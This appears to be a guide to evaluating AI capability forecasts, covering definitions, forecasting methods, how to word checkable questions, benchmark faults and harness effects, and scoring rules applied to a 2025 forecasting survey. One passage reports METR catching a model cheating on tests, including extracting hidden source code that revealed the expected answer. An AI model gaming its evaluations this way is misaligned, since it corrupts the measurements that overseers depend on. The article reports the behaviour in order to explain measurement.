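# How to judge forecasts of AI capabilities, compared with other technology forecasts

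## What AI capability forecasts predict and how they are made

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic claim about what AI systems will be able to do. In 2022 a group of superforecasters (people with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments) and a group of subject experts forecast when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school pupils. Systems reached it in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

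The same people overestimated progress in green technology. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median superforecaster expected a cost of $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So no simple correction, such as assuming that technology moves faster than forecasters think, would have fixed both errors.

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates modern technology forecasting from 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces. The Council's definition of the field covers the invention, timing, performance and rate of spread of a machine or process. For AI, performance and spread need separate forecasts.

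### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, divide the path of an AI capability into three stages:

- Capability: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- Deployment: the ability becomes part of widely used products or ways of working.
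- Transformation: the ability begins to change productivity, employment, national security or relations between states on a measurable scale.

A forecast of AI capabilities and a forecast of their economic effects can give very different dates and both be right. Suppose a researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. If a laboratory has a system in 2030 that handles most office work as well as the staff do, the researcher is right. Employers then have to connect the system to their records, satisfy regulators and reorganise departments, and running it has to cost less than the wages it replaces. If all that takes fifteen years, employment statistics show no large effect before 2045, and the economist is right too.

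Fifteen years would be short compared with the delay for electrification. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. Software spreads faster than electric motors. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own introduction. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat the stages separately without assuming how long the gap between them will be.

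Recent outcomes support this distinction. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, reviewed a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the commentator Benjamin Todd (2026) found a similar split in his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September. Like most forecasters, he had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd is assessing his own work, but someone trying to look good would be unlikely to publicize his error on mathematics.

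A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect AI capabilities to advance quickly and the economy to grow only modestly. Joachim Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. Klement reports that, even under rapid progress, only the AI industry insiders expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year.

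Sorting forecasts by stage does not remove every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and have the same data, still predict very different dates.

### What a prediction of human-level performance compares

A date for "human-level AI" means little unless the forecaster says whose performance sets the level, which tasks count, and whether price matters. Common definitions differ on all three. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports one of these surveys. The table compares the HLMI definition with four others that Sarma and colleagues collect.

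| Definition | Human standard | Tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | Human workers | Every task | Must be lower than the workers' |
| HLMI, survey by Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most human professions | Not part of the definition |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Human level, not specified further | Most economically valuable work | Not part of the definition |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | The best human professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Adequate resources assumed |
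| Cognitive equivalence, Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten domains of cognition, such as reasoning and memory | Not part of the definition |

A system that does a job as well as a typical professional but costs $500 where the professional costs $50 passes Müller and Bostrom's test for that job and fails the AI Impacts test because it is more expensive.

Whether a milestone requires "most" tasks or "every" task matters at least as much, because AI systems are better at some tasks than others. GPT-5 scored 57% overall on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, with critical deficits in long-term memory. One persistent weakness like this can delay a milestone that requires every task by many years while barely delaying one that requires most tasks.

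As the first two rows show, the same abbreviation can stand for two quite different thresholds. Sarma and colleagues themselves slip between them. Their summary uses the AI Impacts meaning, their chapter on definitions uses Müller and Bostrom's, and a later passage attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to the AI Impacts results. (Language models drafted most of their text and the researchers checked it, but people make this mistake as well.)

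Even definitions that look equivalent can draw very different answers. The Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports the latest AI Impacts survey, which went to researchers in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, but they gave the automation of every occupation a 50% chance only by 2098, although machines that did every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues explain a similar gap in the previous survey by saying that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. That explanation fits poorly with the question as Portfolio gives it, which was when every occupation could be automated. AI Impacts says the cause is unclear, though differences in definition and framing may contribute. Anyone who quotes "2042" should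 therefore quote the question with it.

### Five families of methods

The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* follows Alan Porter and Frederick Rossini in sorting the hundreds of forecasting techniques into five families: monitoring, expert opinion, trend extrapolation, modelling and scenarios. Forecasters have applied all five to AI.

Monitoring is the systematic collection of data about a technology. It provides data for forecasts but, as the textbook acknowledges, is not itself a forecasting method. In AI, the research organisations Epoch AI and METR do much of this work. They track the computing power used to train new models, the models' benchmark scores, and their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

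Expert opinion draws on knowledge that data sets lack. Methods of gathering it range from asking a single specialist for a guess to the Delphi method, which RAND developed after the Second World War. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously so that no dominant personality can sway the rest. They then see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. AI forecasting relies on large one-off surveys such as those of AI Impacts, on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, and on standing panels. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answers new questions every month.

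Trend extrapolation extends a measured series forward, assuming that whatever drove it will keep driving it. In an early success for AI forecasting, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in their 1995 textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, then the strongest human player, in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). That forecast looked only two years ahead, and chess had an accepted numerical rating for both humans and machines, which general intelligence lacks. The best-known current equivalent extends METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and may have grown faster since.

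A model forecasts from a set of assumed causes instead of a single line. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 estimated how much computing power the human brain uses, projected when AI developers would be able to match it, and gave a median date of about 2050 for AGI. Tom Davidson's later model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. The inputs are the weak point, because estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude. The National Research Council's general advice to pay less attention to the forecast date than to how it shifts when an assumption changes suits these models well.

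Scenarios are stories about possible futures. Herman Kahn pioneered their formal use at RAND early in the Cold War, to make planners think through events they would rather not consider. Such a scenario can be worth writing even if it is unlikely. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is less traditional because they filled it with numbers that others could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress on those numbers was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

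In practice, these forecasting methods overlap. Scenario writers take their figures from extrapolated trends, and survey respondents have usually seen charts of the same trends. If two methods rely on the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Validity, accuracy, calibration, confidence and usefulness

People call a forecast "good" for several reasons that have little to do with one another.

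- Validity is the degree to which a forecast measures what it claims to and rests on a method that has predicted such things before.
- Accuracy is how close the forecast came to the outcome, by a stated score.
- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: events that a forecaster gives 70% should happen about 70% of the time.
- Confidence is the probability or interval that the forecaster states. How far someone else relies on it is a separate judgement, trust.
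- Usefulness is the improvement that a forecast brings to a decision, compared with the same decision made without it.

A hypothetical software company has to choose, at the start of 2025, between a one-year and a three-year contract with an outside team of programmers. Its managers have two forecasts. The first comes from a real survey, in which the median respondent expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. The result was 40.7%, as Epoch AI reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The second is invented for this example and gives a 70% chance that AI agents will be able to do half of the team's work by December. The managers sign for one year. The agents reach that level in April 2026, four months late, and the company is free to renegotiate, which a three-year contract would have prevented.

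The forecast about agents saved the company money even though it missed its date. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact about mathematics but had no bearing on the contract, and it would also have been invalid for the managers' purpose if they had treated it as a forecast of programming ability.

The miss also does not show that the second forecaster was badly calibrated, since three in ten claims made at 70% should fail. Similarly, an event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve, so a single surprise in the Olympiad forecasts cannot show that the experts were poorly calibrated, though results from a series of questions could. Even well-calibrated forecasts may be of little use. If a forecaster knows that about half of all benchmarks are beaten within a year and gives each one a 50% chance, the forecasts will be well calibrated but will not help anyone tell which benchmarks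 are more likely to be beaten.

A forecast can lack validity even when no one has misjudged the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which presented its expert panel, for this reason. One question asked panellists what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as "rapid", and the institute at first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Being nearly certain that 30% of the panel will choose that word is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance.

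In *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results*, the technology forecaster and consultant John Vanston (2003) argues that validity matters more than accuracy. He wants forecasts to be valid, meaning based on solid facts and proven analytical techniques, and credible, meaning convincing to the people who have to decide. He deliberately avoids the word "accurate" because he thinks forecasts are valuable when they improve decisions, and the best ones often fail to come true because somebody acted on the warning. The National Research Council agrees, and adds that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate, but readers can check its data and method as soon as it is published.

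The argument is sound but incomplete, and it was convenient for Vanston, who sold forecasts, because a forecaster judged only on validity can explain away any miss. His own word "proven" limits this excuse, since a technique can be proven only by comparing its past forecasts with outcomes. Accuracy is therefore still a test of a method over many forecasts, even where it is a poor test of a single one.

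His point about averted outcomes also applies unevenly across the three stages. A government that believes a forecast of mass unemployment may act to prevent it, but a forecast of capability can just as easily help bring about the advance it predicts. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, is an example. Vanston notes that Intel and other manufacturers based research targets on it, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that the semiconductor industry's association wrote it into a formal roadmap. Some of the law's later accuracy therefore came from the industry's efforts to meet it.

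How useful a forecast is depends on who uses it. An agency that guards against AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to know when a dangerous capability will first exist, because harm can come before wide deployment. A labour ministry can often wait for signs of economic change. Both may learn little from "20% by 2030" alone because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, it leaves open whether anything they do would change that probability. A conditional forecast, with one probability if they act and another if they do not, is more useful for their decisions.

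### The order of work

Making a capability forecast, or deciding how far to rely on one, follows a natural order. The first step is to word the question, specifying the stage, the human standard, the tasks, the cost and the date, along with resolution criteria, the written rules that will decide the outcome. The second is to choose a score, which the forecaster should fix before the outcome is known. The third is to look up how the method has done on similar questions, in AI and in other technologies. The fourth is to weigh the money and time a better forecast would take against the stakes of the decision. There is a basis for deciding how much to trust the forecast only after these steps, and the right level of trust may be much lower than the author's stated confidence.

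## Writing a forecast so that it can be checked

Two people who followed every AI release until 2028 could still disagree about whether the forecast "AI will program as well as a human by 2028" had come true. One might compare the AI with a student and the other with a senior engineer, and "by 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends the clairvoyance test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The writer imagines giving the question to someone who can see the future, and rewords it if that person could not tell whether the event had happened.

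To make a capability forecast checkable, the writer settles seven things in order:

1. The capability, described as tasks.
2. The test that stands for the capability, and its version.
3. The human comparison group, if the claim mentions people.
4. The tools, settings and budget that the AI system gets, and what counts as cheating.
5. Who runs the test, and whose report counts.
6. The deadline.
7. What happens if someone corrects, changes or withdraws the test.

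The rest of this section applies these steps to the programming claim. The choices in the example and the testing organisation that carries them out are invented, but the failures those choices guard against all happened.

### The capability and what a test can show about it

Programming includes fixing faults, adding features, designing new systems and working out what customers need. No single test covers all of that, so the forecaster in the example narrows the claim, which concerns only capability, to making a described change to software that the programmer has never seen.

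The next step is to choose a test with good construct validity, which means that its scores are good evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing the benchmarks offered evidence that they were valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough, since reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, but the weaknesses were very common.

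Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, to be a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems. It is weaker evidence of logical reasoning, because a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to do well. Models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data.

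Comparing scores across tests is another way to check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that score higher on one should tend to score higher on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The second condition is hard to meet in AI. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath scores correlate strongly with scores on coding tests, perhaps because both depend on one general factor. A high mathematics score is therefore some evidence of programming ability, but a forecaster who cares about programming should still test it directly.

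### When the test is faulty

Until early 2026, the obvious test for the programming claim would have been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python software. The AI system receives the code and a description of a fault, and its solution counts if it passes tests the system cannot see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

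The checks on SWE-bench Verified's problems were not careful enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

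The flawed 59.4% of the 138 problems comes to 82, or about 16% of the whole set. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tests would have had little chance of scoring above 84%. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the end of that year was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the miss, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. The audit makes it more plausible that they did.

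Contamination, where a test's problems or answers appear in a model's training data, raises scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. With one error lowering scores and contamination raising them, nobody could tell what a score of 80% meant.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI has an interest in how its models score, but the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also found problems. It had already dropped the benchmark because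 some models copied solutions from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Anyone who had switched a forecast to SWE-Bench Pro in February would have needed another benchmark by July.

The forecaster in the example therefore pays for a new test. Experienced engineers write 100 tasks on private software and keep them secret, and the testing organisation labels the set version 1.0. Three other engineers judge each solution without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and a majority vote decides whether it passes. This costs far more than automatic scoring, but no solution fails just because of what it names a function.

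### Which humans

A forecast that AI will perform "as well as a human" needs a human baseline, meaning a measured result from identified people on the same tasks. Only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with a human baseline. Readers also need to know how the testers obtained the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires reports to include the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and any difference between their test and the AI system's. The same details are suitable for reports on programming tests.

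A baseline can mislead even when it is well documented. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, draws on tests with about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve every game. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level, which leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, an AI system that scored 60% on those games would be well above the average tester, despite falling far short of "humans can solve 100%".

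In this example, the testing organisation advertises for 40 professional programmers with at least five years' experience. Each attempts ten tasks, so that every task gets four attempts. They have eight hours per task, are paid $50 an hour, and may search the web but not use an AI assistant. The judges accept 71% of their solutions, which becomes the threshold for the AI system.

A hundred tasks is a small sample. A system with a true success rate of 71% would score between about 62% and 80% in 19 tests out of 20, so it could easily pass or fail by luck. Four times as many tasks would halve that range. Researchers often ignore this uncertainty. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

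### Tools, budget and cheating

A language model takes a test inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, carries out its actions and manages its memory. In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort, because Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when ARC Prize set reasoning effort to "none".

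OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. It reported that similar changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and argued that tests should use the settings that customers get. ARC Prize wants a common, minimal setup so that it can compare models from different companies on equal terms. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

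Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

A forecaster can avoid this by stating the conditions as fully as Epoch AI does for its mathematics benchmark. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the instructions given to the model, a limit of 1,000,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the permitted software with version numbers, and a 30-second limit on each calculation. In the programming example, the AI system may use any harness that its developer offers to customers, because the claim is about what AI can do. It may search the web, as the programmers could, and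 gets the same eight hours and $400 per task as a programmer.

The rules also have to cover cheating. METR (2026) defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

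| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

A question such as "Will any model reach a time horizon of 24 hours by July 2026?" would have resolved No under the first treatment and Yes under the other two. Naming METR's standard method in the question would have settled the answer, but the answer would have relied on a figure that METR does not consider robust. The programming question therefore needs to say that solutions obtained by cheating count as failures, and that a result does not count if the testing organisation declares it unreliable.

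### Who reports, and by when

When OpenAI announced Astra, it gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. A forecasting question that accepted developers' announcements would have resolved at that score, but one that specified ARC Prize's Standard harness would have resolved at 62.7%. Developers have a reason to report the higher score, so an independent tester is usually the better source.

A source may be only partly independent, however. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight. Anyone choosing a source should know about both arrangements, though neither is evidence that a result is wrong.

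The writer also has to decide whether the forecast is about what is true or about what a source will publish. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* assumes it is about what is true unless the question's author stresses otherwise. For AI the two can differ because nobody has tested the best system. In the 2025 survey, the question on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, was resolved using a Gemini 3 Pro result that covered only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. In the programming example, the testing organisation agrees to test the best public system from each of five named developers every six months, and only its reports count.

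Metaculus requires a full date for the deadline. In the example, the test must be completed by December 31, 2028, and the result published by March 31, 2029. Later revisions do not count. Without such a cut-off, a forecast's error can change after it has been scored. The 2025 result for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, was initially 66.3% and was later revised to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled the error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

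### When the test changes

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12, having fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the ranking of models stayed similar but scores rose for all models.

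A forecast of a benchmark score can be checked only if it's clear which version of the benchmark it refers to. For example, someone might have predicted in January that an AI system would score at least 60% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. If every error in the old version caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on it, and the prediction could not have come true. On the new version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers on the day of release, so the prediction could have come true by June.

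A forecast that specifies one version of a test may still become impossible to check, because testers may stop using that version. If the forecast follows the latest version instead, it can still be checked, but the threshold may become easier or harder to reach. When the forecast compares an AI system with people, a better solution is to remove faulty tasks from both scores, as the programming example does.

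Sometimes the measure that a forecast depends on disappears. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. OpenAI then removed the category, so Epoch AI could not score the answers. Testers also tend to lose interest in a benchmark after it saturates, which means that scores are too close to the maximum to show improvement. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so testers may stop using a benchmark before a forecast for the end of 2028 can be checked. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question once forecasting has begun, and advises question writers to include fallback rules from the start.

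With all seven choices made, the question reads:

> Will an AI system match experienced programmers on Task Set 1.0 by December 31, 2028? The set contains 100 described changes to private software. Forty programmers with at least five years' experience, working without AI, had 71% of their solutions accepted. The question resolves Yes if a public AI system, working without human help, has at least 71% accepted in a test completed by the end of December 31, 2028 (UTC). The system may search the web, use any harness its developer offers to customers, and spend up to eight hours and $400 per task. Three engineers judge each solution by majority vote without knowing who wrote it. Solutions obtained by cheating, as METR defines it, count as failures. A result counts only if the testing organisation publishes it by March 31, 2029 and does not declare it unreliable. Later revisions have no effect.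 If the organisation finds a faulty task before that deadline, it removes the task from all scores and recalculates the threshold. The question is void if fewer than 70 tasks remain or if the organisation stops testing before any system has passed. In all other cases, it resolves No.

Two strangers could resolve this question the same way without using their own judgement, though they would still depend on the engineers'. The title also claims much less than "AI will program as well as a human", in line with the Metaculus rule that a headline should not claim more than the criteria.

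### Narrow questions and broad ones

A system could pass Task Set 1.0 and still be unable to run a software project for a year. This is a drawback of precise wording, and some of the most important questions are hard to word precisely. For example, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, although the model nearly reached the maximum score on ARC Prize's benchmark. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

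Broad forecasts are harder to score than narrow ones. In August, the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten of its writer's own forecasts. A narrow one, that AI would solve the hardest problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, was easy to score because several systems had perfect results. A broader one was that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. When she asked two AI models to help score it, one answered that this had probably happened without being documented and the other that it probably had not happened, and she recorded the outcome as unclear. A forecast that AI could write a publishable mathematics paper was also ambiguous. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough to write the paper.

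Planned Obsolescence also points out that tasks which are easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI systems. A clear goal and a quick way to check success help both the person resolving a forecast and the developers training a model for the task. This is a serious objection to relying on narrow questions alone, because a forecaster who keeps only the questions that resolve cleanly will tend to see faster progress than there is in messier work.

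Expert judges can make it possible to resolve broader questions, but judging takes time and can leave some cases unclear. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, but some answers were still borderline. Metaculus, by contrast, rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

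Metaculus suggests replacing a broad question with several specific ones. Instead of "Will the US decline as a world power?", a writer can ask about the country's GDP rank, the dollar's share of foreign reserves and the national debt. The programming claim could similarly be split into one question about Task Set 1.0, another about maintaining a product for six months, and a third in which a named panel judges whether AI can do a programmer's whole job. Narrow questions are better for building a track record, which requires many undisputed outcomes. For a single expensive decision, such as whether to stop hiring programmers, the panel's question is worth the effort even if a few borderline cases remain.

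## Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A score turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, so that people can compare forecasters with one another and with a simple rule. The 2025 AI Digest survey is a good example because its organisers published the questions in advance and the results afterwards, including the inaccurate forecasts.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked people what they expected AI to do in 2025. It ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had eleven questions, all optional. Five were about benchmark scores, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, one about revenue and one about public concern. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering the data.

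Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as covering only cognitive tasks, by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

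| Question | Value first shown | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
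| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0, an expert's reference solution scores 1, and better solutions score above 1.

In late December, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model. The best reported scores jumped to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and the organisers updated the figures that respondents saw. This timing partly explains the nearly perfect median forecast on FrontierMath. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The AI Futures Project counts 138 people on the leaderboard in the first group and 275 in the second. Pooling the two groups happened to give a median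 of 40%.

The largest misses were on Cybench and revenue. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. The organisers had also told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. The revenue question also started from an old figure. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew 4.8-fold in a year, and many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

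### Yes-or-no questions

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

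The logarithmic score depends only on q, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

Log score = −ln(q)

Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score only by stating the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier's search in 1950 for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability b but states p, the expected Brier score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which simplifies to (p − b)² + b(1 − b). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals b.

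A tournament that scored forecasts by the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) would reward forecasters for exaggerating. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average difference of 0.42 if they say 70%, but only 0.30 if they say 100%.

The logarithmic score penalizes a confident mistake more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose two people forecast ten events, nine of which happen. The bold forecaster says 99.9% every time and the cautious one says 70%. The bold forecaster has the better average Brier score (0.10 against 0.13, where lower is better), but the cautious one has the better average logarithmic score (0.44 against 0.69), because the single miss at 99.9% adds 6.9 to the bold forecaster's total before averaging. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0% for something that happens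 receives an infinite penalty. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the Brier score as the more forgiving one.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should depend on the decision the forecasts will inform. An agency that would ignore a threat with a 0.1% probability but prepare for one with a 2% probability needs the logarithmic score, because the Brier score hardly separates those two forecasts when the threat turns out to be real (0.998 against 0.960).

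The survey asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models by the end of 2025. Three of the four questions resolved, all as Yes.

| Question | Median forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity reaches Medium | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk reaches High | 30% | 0.4900 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy reaches Medium | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.43 |
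| Mean | | 0.2575 | 0.72 |
| Mean for a constant 50% | | 0.2500 | 0.69 |

On both scores, the median forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. This is almost no evidence about the forecasters' skill, because the outcome was about equally likely under either set of probabilities. If the questions were independent, all three events would happen 11.7% of the time under the median forecasts (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65) and 12.5% of the time if each had a 50% chance. One different outcome could also have reversed the comparison. If the CBRN level had stayed below High, the forecasts' mean Brier score would have been 0.124, about half the score for always answering 50%.

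### Numbers and ranges

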